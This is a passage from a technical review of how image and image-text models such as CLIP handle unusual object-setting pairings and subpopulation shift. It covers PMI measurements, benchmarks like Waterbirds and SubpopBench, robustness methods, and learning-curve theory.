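If 5,000 captions contain both words, the pair appears ten times as often as it would by chance, and its PMI is ln 10, or about 2.3. The table shows two more invented pairs.

| Pair | Captions with each word | Expected together | Observed together | PMI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| broom, kitchen | 100,000 and 2,000,000 | 500 | 5,000 | 2.3 |
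| broom, beach | 100,000 and 4,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 | −4.6 |
| ocarina, flute | 400 and 40,000 | 0.04 | 10 | 5.5 |

A low co-occurrence count can mean that a concept is unusual in a setting or that the concept is rare overall. For example, "broom" and "beach" appear together in ten captions, as do "ocarina" and "flute". The first pair appears a hundred times less often than chance predicts, while the second pair is closely associated and has a low count only because few captions mention ocarinas.

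PMI is unreliable when the expected count is small. A single caption containing both "ocarina" and "flute" would give a PMI of 3.2. Qu and Xie therefore used only the 21,718 words that appear more than 10,000 times in LAION-400M. Even with this cutoff, two words that appear in 10,000 captions each have an expected count of 0.25, so by chance alone, no caption would contain both about 78% of the time. Because zero has no logarithm, Qu and Xie also added one to every pair's count.

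The PMI values in their examples range from −16.3 to −23.9. Every pair looks extremely unusual because they divide by the number of words in their vocabulary rather than the number of captions. Adding 19.1 converts the values to the scale used here, so the speaker and the cable score about 0 and the speaker and the butter about −4.7. The pairs stay in the same order, so the correlations don't change.

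Earlier work used PMI to correct mistakes in image recognition. In *Using Web Co-occurrence Statistics for Improving Image Categorization*, Bengio, Dean and colleagues (2013) counted how often object names appeared within 20 words of each other in a few billion web documents, then raised a classifier's scores for objects that fitted the others in the picture. The share of correct labels among its top five rose from 50.6% to 53.1%. Context is useful evidence in ordinary scenes, so it isn't surprising that models learn to rely on it. The result also suggests that text can show which objects belong together in pictures. But Bengio and colleagues discarded every pair with a negative PMI, so their result isn't evidence that text can identify unusual pairs.

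### What captions leave out

People tend to leave the obvious out of captions, a habit researchers call *reporting bias*. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* explains it using the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone posting a photo from a match is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say how many people are standing behind the field.

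The paper measures how often captions contain words about position, number, time and negation. Phrases such as "left of" and "under" appear in 0.3% of the captions in LAION-2B, compared with 3.2% for the word "black" alone. A check of 100 examples suggested that only 0.1% of captions describe a position visible in the picture.

People are more likely to mention positions and what is absent from a photo when asked to. In one study, annotators captioned the same 100 photos under different instructions. With the instructions used for COCO, 8 captions described a position and 2 said what was absent. When the instructions asked for this information, 14 described a position and 52 said what was absent. Asking only for longer captions produced more positions and counts but nothing about what was absent.

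None of this measures settings directly, but the same habit probably applies to them, since few people would add "in a kitchen" to the caption for a photo of a stove. Collecting more captions wouldn't help, because people would leave out the same things.

Reporting bias affects PMI only when it depends on which concept and setting appear together. Suppose captions name the kitchen in half of all kitchen photos, whatever else is there. The count for "kitchen" and the count for "broom" with "kitchen" both halve, and the PMI stays the same. But if captions name the kitchen in only a tenth of kitchen photos that show a stove, the joint count is a fifth of what it would otherwise be, and the PMI of "stove" and "kitchen" drops by ln 5, or 1.6. If captions always name the kitchen when there is a horse in it, the PMI of "horse" and "kitchen" rises by ln 2, or 0.7. PMI therefore understates both how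 typical the usual settings are and how unusual the strange ones are.

Captions seldom name settings such as floors, walls and weather, so for these it is better to count labelled or automatically tagged pictures. But an automatic tagger may also rely on context and so miss a broom on a beach, as CLIP would.

### Accuracy on unusual pairs

Qu and Xie tested whether PMI predicts CLIP's mistakes by building a test called GenPairs:

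1. They took pairs of words from LAION-400M captions in which one word names an ImageNet object and the other doesn't. The pairs cover the whole range of PMI and include some that never share a caption.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, removed words that can't easily be drawn, such as "success", and wrote a one-sentence caption for each remaining pair.
3. An image generator, Flux.1-dev, made a picture from each caption, 200,000 in all.
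4. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M chose among the ImageNet classes.

Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest, a relative drop of about 30%. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, but this must describe averages over groups of pictures, because CLIP's answer to any one picture is either right or wrong. The 14-point gap is therefore more informative. The gap was 18 points when the researchers averaged the PMI of all word pairs in each caption.

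The gap was only slightly smaller for larger models. Across four models trained on the same data, it fell from 14.8 points for the smallest to 13.4 for the largest.

The main weakness of GenPairs is that a generator trained on few images of a speaker with butter on it may draw the speaker badly, and CLIP would then fail because the image is poor. Qu and Xie acknowledge this.

Their other test, ImageNet-Paste, starts from real photos. For each ImageNet class, they chose extra objects with a range of PMIs, generated a cut-out of each, and pasted it at a random place in a photo of the class, covering at most a tenth of the picture. The gap was 10 points and the correlation was 0.75. This is better evidence because the main object is real and every class appears with both likely and unlikely extra objects.

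Pasting can itself cause errors. *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) describes object detectors that made mistakes even when the pasted object came from the same photo. In one case, a detector labeled a cow's foot near a television as a "remote". But every picture in ImageNet-Paste has something pasted into it, so a general effect of pasting would lower accuracy at every PMI and couldn't produce the gap by itself.

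Qu and Xie then trained CLIP further on ImageNet photos with objects pasted in. On new pasted photos, the gap shrank from 10 points to 1. On GenPairs, this training did hardly any better than the same training on unedited photos. This may be because CLIP learned to ignore small cut-outs, which wouldn't help when the butter is part of the scene. Anyone trying to fix this kind of weakness should therefore test the result on pictures made in a different way from the training pictures.

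#### Chatbots built on CLIP

To test whether chatbots have the same problem, Qu and Xie trained a version of LLaVA with a CLIP encoder trained on LAION-400M. They gave it questions about real photos and averaged the PMI of all the word pairs in each question and its answer.

| Questions | Encoder | Gap between top and bottom 5% | Correlation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| TextVQA, about writing in pictures | LAION-400M | 15 points | 0.70 |
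| VQAv2, open-ended | LAION-400M | 15 points | 0.62 |
| VQAv2, yes or no | LAION-400M | 4 points | 0.80 |
| TextVQA | OpenAI | 10 points | 0.76 |
| VQAv2, open-ended | OpenAI | 13 points | 0.73 |

PMI from LAION-400M also predicted the accuracy of the version with OpenAI's encoder, whose training data is secret. Web datasets seem to have mostly the same unusual pairings, just as they have mostly the same rare concepts.

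These results provide weaker evidence about vision than the CLIP tests do. A high PMI between question and answer means the answer is a usual one for that question, and a language model can often guess it without the picture. Giving LLaVA the questions without pictures would show how much of the gap comes from guessing.

Qu and Xie also found that when the correct answer was "yes", LLaVA answered "yes" more often if the words in the question had a high PMI. They interpret this as a bias towards "yes". It could also mean that LLaVA recognises usual scenes better. Questions whose correct answer is "no" could distinguish the explanations, because a bias would cause more mistakes on them as PMI rises.

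### Combinations that never appear together

Wiedemer and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since CLIP did nearly as well on combinations missing from its training data as on those it contained, and the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted its success. In the broom example, the geometric mean is about 447,000 for the kitchen and 632,000 for the beach, so it predicts slightly better results on the beach, while PMI predicts much worse ones.

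The two studies measured different things, however.

| | Qu and Xie, CLIP tests | Wiedemer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Name the ImageNet object | Match photos with captions |
| Success | Top answer is right | Right match is among the first ten |
| Pictures | Generated, or photos with generated objects pasted in | 1,000 photos from Flickr-1K and 5,000 from COCO-5K |
| Unusual combination | Two words with a low PMI | Objects that no training pair contains all together |

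In retrieval, a model searching 1,000 photos may rank the right one in the top ten by recognising either the broom or the beach, whereas in classification only the broom counts and the beach can mislead the model. The mistake that Qu and Xie were looking for is therefore less likely to lower a model's score in retrieval than in classification.

The Flickr and COCO photos show real scenes, most of them ordinary, whereas GenPairs includes an image of a muffin balanced on a rifle.

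Wiedemer and colleagues call a combination unseen if the caption and image tags of the same training pair never contain all of its objects. A photo with ten objects has 45 pairs of objects, and all of those pairs could be common even if the ten objects never appeared together. This is probably why nearly all the examples counted as unseen when the model searched for captions. In a small dataset, even two ordinary objects may never appear together by chance. If each appears in 1,000 of 3 million image-text pairs, the expected number of image-text pairs with both is only 0.33. An unseen combination can therefore be normal, even though its PMI can't be estimated.

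Both studies support the view that CLIP can recognise what is in a combination it hasn't seen. Even at the lowest PMIs in GenPairs, it kept about 70% of its accuracy. Neither study settles whether an unusual setting lowers accuracy in unedited photos. An easy first test would be to calculate PMI and the geometric mean for the same photos and fit one model to both.

### Real photos with unusual neighbours

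In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in unedited COCO photos. People had labelled 80 kinds of object in these photos, so the counts don't depend on captions. The researchers divided PMI by −ln *p*(*a*,*b*), which gives a score between −1 and 1 that is easier to compare between common and rare objects. On this scale, "broom" and "kitchen" would score 0.20, and "broom" and "beach" would score −0.26.

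For each kind of object, they compared photos that included one of its most typical companions with photos that included one of its least typical. They excluded photos that had both. OpenAI's CLIP scored 9.5 points lower on the photos with untypical companions, and an OpenCLIP model trained on two billion image-caption pairs scored 11.0 points lower. Several object detectors and a classifier trained without captions scored 5.4 to 9.5 points lower.

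This makes it unlikely that the effect comes only from generated pictures. But objects photographed with things they rarely appear alongside may also be smaller or partly hidden, and the researchers didn't match the photos for this. One of their results suggests that such differences matter. They tested COCO-trained detectors on photos from another dataset, Objects365. The gap was 2 to 3 points when they used COCO's counts to define what was typical, but 4 to 5 points when they used Objects365's own counts. If the detectors' training data were the whole cause, COCO's counts should have predicted the failures better. Another possible explanation is that Objects365's counts are more reliable.

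Gairola and colleagues also generated 5,523 scenes, some with objects that never share a photo in COCO. To check that the objects were recognizable, they asked people to list everything they could identify. People found the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it was alone and 97.3% of scenes where its companions never appear with it in COCO. Between the same two kinds of scene, the classifier DINOv3, after further training on COCO, dropped from 98.0% to 67.0%. The check used an early version of the scenes, but it is good evidence that badly drawn objects don't explain the drop.

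Chatbots also make mistakes when an object and its surroundings don't match. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots whether certain objects were in 50 COCO photos. The chatbots scored between 96 and 100 out of 100 when the questions fitted the scene, but only about 60 on the same photos when the questions were about unexpected objects that were there or expected ones that weren't. GPT-5 missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

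Li and colleagues attribute the drop purely to context, but the new questions were also about different objects, such as a vehicle instead of a baseball bat, and some of these may have been harder to see. The test was also small, with only fifty questions. On the full set of 2,000 questions, where guessing would score about 50, GPT-5 scored 78.6 and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.6.

### Leaving combinations out of the training data

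Correlations can't settle whether a missing combination causes the failure. For that, someone has to train models with and without it.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, did this with simple pictures that vary in two properties, such as the colour and identity of a digit. Networks trained from scratch did badly on combinations that weren't in their training data, and training on four times as many pictures of the same combinations hardly helped. In that experiment each colour appeared with only one digit, so the network could not have learned to tell the two properties apart from any number of such pictures. Adding new combinations did help. When the training data included at least three-quarters of all the combinations, accuracy on the rest was above 90% in most of the datasets.

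When more combinations are possible, a model can generalize after seeing a smaller share of them. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) studies whether a model can tell which properties belong to the same object. CLIP's method didn't work on new combinations, but models trained from scratch could handle them after seeing about 30% of the possible objects, when there were at least 2,500 possible objects.

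Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models, with the style of the picture as the setting. One model's training data included the test classes in photos and several other styles but never as sketches, though it included sketches of other classes. Another model's training data also included sketches of the test classes. The team repeated the comparison with clip art in place of sketches.

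| Test pictures | Class and style never together | Class and style together | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clip art | 27.6% | 36.6% | 9.0 points |
| Sketches | 28.1% | 44.3% | 16.2 points |

CLIP recognised many sketches of things that never appeared as sketches in its training data, but including such sketches in training helped a lot. Some of the improvement may come from having more examples of the test classes, regardless of style.

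Accuracy also depended on which other sketches were in the training data. A model trained on no sketches scored 30.1%, slightly better than the one trained on sketches of some classes. Kempf and colleagues suspected that training on those sketches had biased CLIP toward predicting the same classes for every sketch. When they replaced them with sketches of things that weren't among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%, closing about half of the gap.

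The same design could settle the question for objects and places. Researchers could train two CLIP models on datasets with the same number of brooms and the same number of kitchens, but include brooms in kitchens in only one dataset. They would then test both models on classification and retrieval, using the same real photos of brooms in kitchens. If the missing combination lowered accuracy in classification but not in retrieval, the difference in task would explain most of the disagreement between Qu and Xie's results and those of Wiedemer and colleagues.

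## Testing accuracy when the mix of subgroups changes

Poor accuracy in one setting barely lowers a model's overall accuracy as long as that setting is rare. Suppose a bird classifier is right on 97% of photos with a usual background and 60% of photos with an unusual one. If 95% of the test photos have a usual background, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60%, or 95.2%. If only half do, the same classifier's overall accuracy is 78.5%.

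A *subgroup* is a part of the data that shares a class and an attribute, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, treat the training and test data as mixtures of the same subgroups with different weights:

$$p_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \alpha_g\, p_g \qquad\qquad p_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g\, p_g$$

Here *p*_g is the distribution of pictures and labels within subgroup *g*, and each set of weights adds up to one. A *subpopulation shift* occurs when the α weights differ from the β weights.

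If *A*_g is the accuracy on subgroup *g*, overall test accuracy is the sum of β_g × *A*_g. Because this is a weighted average, it can't be lower than the lowest *A*_g, whatever the mix. That lowest value is called *worst-group accuracy*, and it is 60% in the example. This limit holds only while the pictures within each subgroup stay the same.

### Four kinds of shift

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, distinguish four basic kinds of shift, which often occur together. The examples here are invented.

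| Kind | Training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute goes with one class much more than in the test data | Most cows are on grass and most camels on sand |
| Attribute imbalance | An attribute is rare | Few photos of any animal show it at night |
| Class imbalance | A class is rare | There are 900 dogs for every ringtail |
| Missing attribute | An attribute never appears with a class | No photo shows a dog in snow |

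They divide a picture *x* into core features, which show the object itself, and attributes *a*, such as the background. The probability of class *y* is then a product of three terms:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \times \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \times P(y)$$

The first term is the evidence from the object, which should be the same in training and testing. The second is the attribute term, which is above 1 when the attribute is more common with this class than in general. Its logarithm is a form of PMI. The third is the class term, which is how common the class is. Class imbalance distorts the class term, and the other three kinds of shift distort the attribute term. If dogs never appear in snow in the training data, the attribute term is zero, so a model that followed the training frequencies exactly would never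 recognise a dog in snow.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds to test for spurious correlation. They cut birds out of photos and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In training, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, where the task is to tell whether someone has blond hair and few of the blond people are men. Rudner and colleagues list the subgroup sizes:

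| Dataset | Subgroup | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
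| | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

In these counts, a land background is 19 times as common among landbirds as among waterbirds (the attribute term), and there are 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds (the class term). For a waterbird on land, both terms favour the wrong answer, with combined odds of 62 to 1. For a landbird on water, the attribute term favours the wrong answer by 19 to 1, but the class term favours the right one, which reduces the odds to 5.7 to 1. We therefore expect waterbirds on land to be the hardest subgroup.

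A standard network trained the ordinary way averaged 97.3% accuracy on Waterbirds, with each subgroup weighted by its share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst subgroup was 60.0%. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The network got practically every training picture right, including the exceptions, so it had memorised the 56 waterbirds on land without learning to ignore the background.

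The CelebA figure has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points because the test set contains only 180 blond men. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) also argues that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because it relies on a binary gender label assigned by an outside annotator.

### BREEDS, MetaShift and WILDS

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests models on subgroups that are missing from the training data. It groups ImageNet classes into broader superclasses and randomly splits the classes in each one between training and testing. A network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians as dogs. ImageNet's own hierarchy groups words by meaning, so umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings". *BREEDS* rearranges this hierarchy by appearance and uses it to make four tasks with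 13 to 30 superclasses each.

To check that the tasks were fair, people were shown pictures from two unnamed superclasses and asked to sort new pictures into the right one. They did almost as well on unfamiliar varieties as on familiar ones, whereas the networks' accuracy dropped by more than 30% in most cases. Retraining a network's last layer on the new varieties recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

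BREEDS properly measures accuracy on unseen subgroups only for networks trained from scratch on its training half. CLIP has almost certainly seen subgroups such as Dalmatians in its own training. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) still uses two of the BREEDS tasks, Living-17 and Entity-30, for models that learn from 4, 8 or 16 labelled pictures.

MetaShift is a method for building datasets from ordinary photos grouped by context. In the version Yang and colleagues use, cats are mostly indoors and dogs are mostly outdoors. This version is a mild test because its smallest subgroup makes up 8.6% of the training data, compared with 1.2% in Waterbirds.

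WILDS is a collection of datasets with distribution shifts that occur in practice. Its Camelyon17 dataset contains tissue images from different hospitals, and the hospital is the attribute. CivilComments, another dataset in the collection, contains online comments, not images.

### Which methods help

Group DRO, the method Sagawa and colleagues tested, makes subgroups with a high loss, meaning large errors, count more in training. At first it didn't improve the worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA, because a network that has memorised every training picture has almost no loss in any subgroup. When they added a strong penalty on large network weights, which prevented memorisation, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds. Average accuracy fell by about a percentage point on both.

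Other methods are simpler. *Resampling* shows the network rare classes or subgroups more often, and *reweighting* counts errors on them more heavily. DFR and CRT train the whole network normally and then retrain only its last layer on balanced data.

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, SubpopBench, compares 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photos, chest X-rays and text, using over 10,000 trained models. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the methods had no subgroup labels and could balance only the classes. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are sets of chest X-rays.

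| Method | Waterbirds (spurious correlation) | CheXpert (mainly class imbalance) | MIMIC-CXR (attribute imbalance) | Living-17 (missing varieties) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 41.7% | 68.6% | 27.7% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 74.7% | 67.4% | 31.1% |
| Reweighting | 71.9% | 73.7% | 67.0% | 27.7% |
| Resampling | 70.0% | 74.3% | 67.5% | 31.4% |
| CRT | 76.3% | 74.6% | 68.1% | 31.1% |
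| DFR | 89.0% | 75.8% | 67.1% | 26.3% |

The methods help a lot with class imbalance and somewhat with spurious correlation. DFR's 89.0% on Waterbirds probably overstates its performance, because DFR retrains the last layer on the validation images, where each class is already split evenly between the two backgrounds.

None of the methods in the table helps with attribute imbalance. The small gains on Living-17 aren't convincing. Its classes are all the same size, so resampling should give the same result as ordinary training. Their scores differ by 3.7 points, which suggests how much scores can vary for other reasons.

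To find out why, Yang and colleagues balanced the training of the image encoder and of the last layer separately. These are the average changes in worst-group accuracy:

| Kind of shift | Balanced encoder training | Balanced last layer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Missing attribute | −0.4 | −0.4 |

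With spurious correlation or class imbalance, the encoder has apparently learned the features it needs, and the last layer gives too much weight to the background or the common class. This is easy to correct, but if an encoder has never learned to recognise dogs in snow, rebalancing the existing training pictures can't fix that.

Scores from different studies aren't directly comparable. With ordinary training of the same type of network on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, Yang and colleagues got 69.1% and Rudner and colleagues got 74.9%. These differences are larger than the gains from many of the methods.

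#### Choosing which version of a model to keep

Training produces many versions of a model, with different settings and stopping points, and developers choose one using validation data. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing with an ideal choice based on the test results. Choosing the version with the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 10.2 points below the ideal choice on average, and 30.9 points below on CheXpert. The gap shrank to 2.4 points on average and 0.4 on CheXpert when they chose the version with the highest accuracy on its worst *class*, which requires no subgroup labels.

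### Where worst-group accuracy misleads

Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure a model's *precision*, the share of its positive answers that are right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease. One model finds 60 of the 100 and raises 20 false alarms, so its worst-group accuracy is 60% and its precision is 75%. Another finds 90 and raises 90 false alarms, so its worst-group accuracy is 90% but its precision is only 50%. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class.

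**The lowest of many noisy scores tends to underestimate the true worst-group accuracy.** If a model were 80% accurate on each of 350 subgroups with 50 test pictures each, its measured worst-group accuracy would be about 62%. NICO++, another dataset in SubpopBench, has about this many subgroups, with 60 classes in six settings such as grass and dim light. Two of the methods have a worst-group accuracy of exactly 33.3% on it in all three runs, which suggests that the worst subgroup has only a handful of test pictures.

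Choosing between models is also difficult when subgroups are small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) attributes erratic results to validation sets with only two pictures per minority subgroup.

The pictures within a subgroup can change too. For example, waterbirds on land could be mostly gulls in training and mostly pelicans in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by changing the mix within minority subgroups. An earlier method, PDE, had slightly better worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% after the change.

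### Image-text models

Yang and colleagues also took image encoders with the same design but different earlier training and trained each one further on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Worst-group accuracy was 40% for each of two CLIP encoders, 70% for an encoder trained on 14 million labelled pictures, and 83% for one trained on 3.6 billion Instagram photos and their hashtags. One of the CLIP encoders had learned from over two billion image-text pairs, so a large dataset wasn't enough to ensure high worst-group accuracy. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised the CLIP encoders' worst-group accuracy to 76% and 78%, which suggests that the encoders could already tell the birds apart. Zero-shot CLIP, which skips the further training, could behave differently.

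Attributes other than background are also worth testing. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tests many CLIP-type models on several kinds of change. One of the best models was 65.2% accurate when backgrounds varied, but only 36.7% when viewpoint changed and 39.3% when scale changed.

Some systems give a set of possible labels and adjust its size so that it includes the right one in a chosen share of cases, called the *coverage*. Average coverage, like average accuracy, can hide poor results for some classes. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026), CLIP was 64% accurate on a test of car models, but its sets included the right label only 18% of the time for the worst class. SigLIP, a similar system, was 91% accurate, and its coverage for the worst class was 52%, about as low as chance alone would make the lowest of so many classes.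 On an easy test of food photos, hardly any classes fell below the level expected from chance. Worst-group accuracy would also be a better measure if it were compared with the minimum expected from chance.

Larger prediction sets can restore coverage without making the system useful. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) reports that, after a move from one collection of skin images to another, OpenAI's CLIP seldom abstained, but its sets listed nearly all five possible diagnoses. Anyone measuring coverage should therefore also report set size.

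The evidence that further training helps is weak when the attribute is a person's demographic group. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (2025) repeats experiments on medical images in which CLIP did better for Asian, male and non-Hispanic patients. Further training on these images improved some measures, but the results varied too much between runs to be convincing.

The choice of test pictures also affects such findings. *From Global to Local* (2025) measures social bias in 29 CLIP-type models, both on a whole dataset and on clusters of similar pictures within it. The bias in a cluster often differed from the overall bias, so a different mix of test pictures could change which models seem most biased.

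### Choosing a benchmark

Bell and colleagues compared the published SubpopBench results and found that the best methods often differ between benchmarks. For example, DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++ when subgroup labels were available. They attribute such differences to the benchmarks measuring different things. Noise may also contribute, because DFR was the best method on both datasets when Yang and colleagues withheld the labels.

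They suggest measuring how much a spurious correlation makes a task harder. Train one model normally and another with errors reweighted by subgroup size, then compare the probabilities they give to the right answers in the worst subgroup:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{right answers} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{right answers} \mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

A high *K* means reweighting helps a lot, so the correlation was a large part of the problem. *K* is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.18 for MetaShift and −0.47 for NICO++. Someone with a new dataset would calculate its *K*, find the benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that works best on that benchmark.

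This approach gave the best or joint best result on five of eight datasets, but the benefit is small. Its largest gain over the method with the best average across all the benchmarks was about 2 points, and on MetaShift it did 3.6 points worse than that method. It is therefore safer to try several methods on the new data, starting with group DRO, CRT, resampling and reweighting, which Bell and colleagues found consistently good.

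For testing a model rather than choosing a method, the kind of shift matters most:

| Worry | Benchmark | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on the background | Waterbirds | Pasted birds and only two classes |
| The same, in ordinary photos | MetaShift | Mild shift |
| New varieties of a known class will appear | BREEDS | Unsuitable for models that have already seen them |
| Known classes will appear in new settings | NICO++ | Very noisy worst-group scores |
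| Images will come from a new hospital | Camelyon17 | Tissue images only |
| Some classes are rare | ImageNet-LT | Made by removing pictures |

A benchmark can show that a type of model has a weakness, but estimating accuracy for a particular use requires pictures from that use. Given the model's accuracy on each subgroup in those pictures, one can calculate overall accuracy for any expected mix of subgroups, as in the bird example.

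### When subgroup labels don't exist

Most datasets have class labels but no labels for background, light or viewpoint. Without those labels, the easiest substitute is to choose a model by its *worst-class accuracy*, but this misses failures on waterbirds on land if the model does well on waterbirds overall.

Labelling a small part of the data is usually the best next step. Rudner and colleagues needed subgroup labels only for the 1,199 validation pictures in Waterbirds, and their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.8%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO with labels for all the data. Testing on 100 pictures from a subgroup measures its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. Finding 100 waterbirds on land at random would mean looking through about 8,500 training pictures, so it makes sense to search with an automatic tagger such as RAM++ and then check the results by hand.

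Group DRO can improve accuracy on the worst subgroup even when the subgroup labels are imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original subgroups, compared with 86.7% using the correct attribute and 37.8% with ordinary training.

It is also possible to guess the subgroups from a model's mistakes. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024), Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues do this in four steps:

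1. Train a model normally and calculate its loss on each picture in a held-out set.
2. From each class, take equal numbers of the pictures with the highest and lowest losses. The high-loss pictures include more of the minority subgroup.
3. Retrain the last layer on these pictures.
4. Repeat with different numbers of pictures, and choose the version that does best on its worst part of another held-out set, which a separate method has divided automatically.

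This approach can also help with a spurious attribute nobody has noticed. The researchers made pictures with two such attributes and supplied labels for only one. Methods that used those labels did worse on the two attributes together than methods that relied less on labels. But a high loss can mean that a picture has the wrong label or is hard to recognise, so someone should look at the high-loss pictures before training on them.

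Some methods described as needing no subgroup labels still use them to choose the final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) acknowledges that all the methods it compares do this. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses no subgroup labels in training or validation. Even then, measuring worst-group accuracy requires a test set with subgroup labels, so someone still has to decide which subgroups matter and find pictures of them.

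## Choosing a curve for how accuracy grows with the number of examples

To predict how much collecting more pictures of a rare concept will help, we have to assume a curve relating accuracy to the number of pictures. Curves that fit the existing data equally well can differ by a factor of a thousand in how many pictures they predict are needed to reach a target accuracy. Knowing why rare concepts are learned badly helps narrow the choice of curve.

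### What a dataset misses

If each picture has a probability *p* of showing a concept, the chance that none of *n* random pictures shows it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about *e*^(−*pn*). Suppose one picture in a million shows a night snake. A dataset of a million pictures has a 37% chance of containing none, and a dataset of 3 million has a 5% chance. In 400 million pictures, we would expect 400 pictures of night snakes. But if one picture in a billion shows a night snake on a wet road, a dataset of 400 million has a 67% chance of containing no such picture.

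Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, adds this up over all the things a picture might show. His imaginary learner gets an item right if it has seen that item before and wrong otherwise, so its expected error is

$$E_n = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n$$

The table shows this formula applied to 50,000 varieties of thing, both when they are all equally common and when they follow a Zipf distribution, where the second most common variety is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent as the first, and so on.

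| Training pictures | Error, equal frequencies | Error, Zipf | Varieties never seen, Zipf |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 99.0% | 56.7% | 49,700 |
| 5,000 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 47,700 |
| 50,000 | 36.8% | 17.0% | 37,300 |
| 500,000 | 0.005% | 2.4% | 8,900 |

With equal frequencies, the error falls exponentially. With the Zipf distribution, each of the first two tenfold increases in data lowers the error by about 20 points, so the decline is nearly log-linear. The third lowers it by only 15 points, because few varieties are left to discover. Hutter also considers infinitely many varieties whose frequencies fall faster, with the *i*th variety's frequency proportional to 1/*i*^(α+1). The error then follows a power law, proportional to *n*^(−α/(1+α)). If α is 1, halving the error takes four times as much data.

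Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, gets the same power law from a similar model. He also gets a logistic (S-shaped) curve by assuming that new things become easier to learn as the learner masters more of them. He warns that a good fit doesn't reveal how the learner works, because several unrelated mechanisms can produce the same shape.

The same reasoning applies within a single concept, whose varieties are its poses, settings and breeds. But in these models, training on one variety of snake doesn't help with recognizing another. Real networks learn from examples of related varieties, so they need fewer examples than the formula implies.

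### Feldman's long-tail theory

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, asked how a learner should treat something it has seen only once. Networks often fit nearly every training picture, even strange or mislabelled ones, and textbooks usually treat this as a fault. Feldman showed that it can be necessary for good accuracy. His basic model makes these assumptions:

- The data consists of *N* subpopulations, each with a single correct label.
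- Examples of other subpopulations often aren't enough to work out that label.
- The learner may know the general spread of frequencies, but not which subpopulations are common.
- The training set is a random sample of *n* examples.

The main result, for subpopulations that appear once in the training set, is

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{expected number of these examples the model gets wrong}$$

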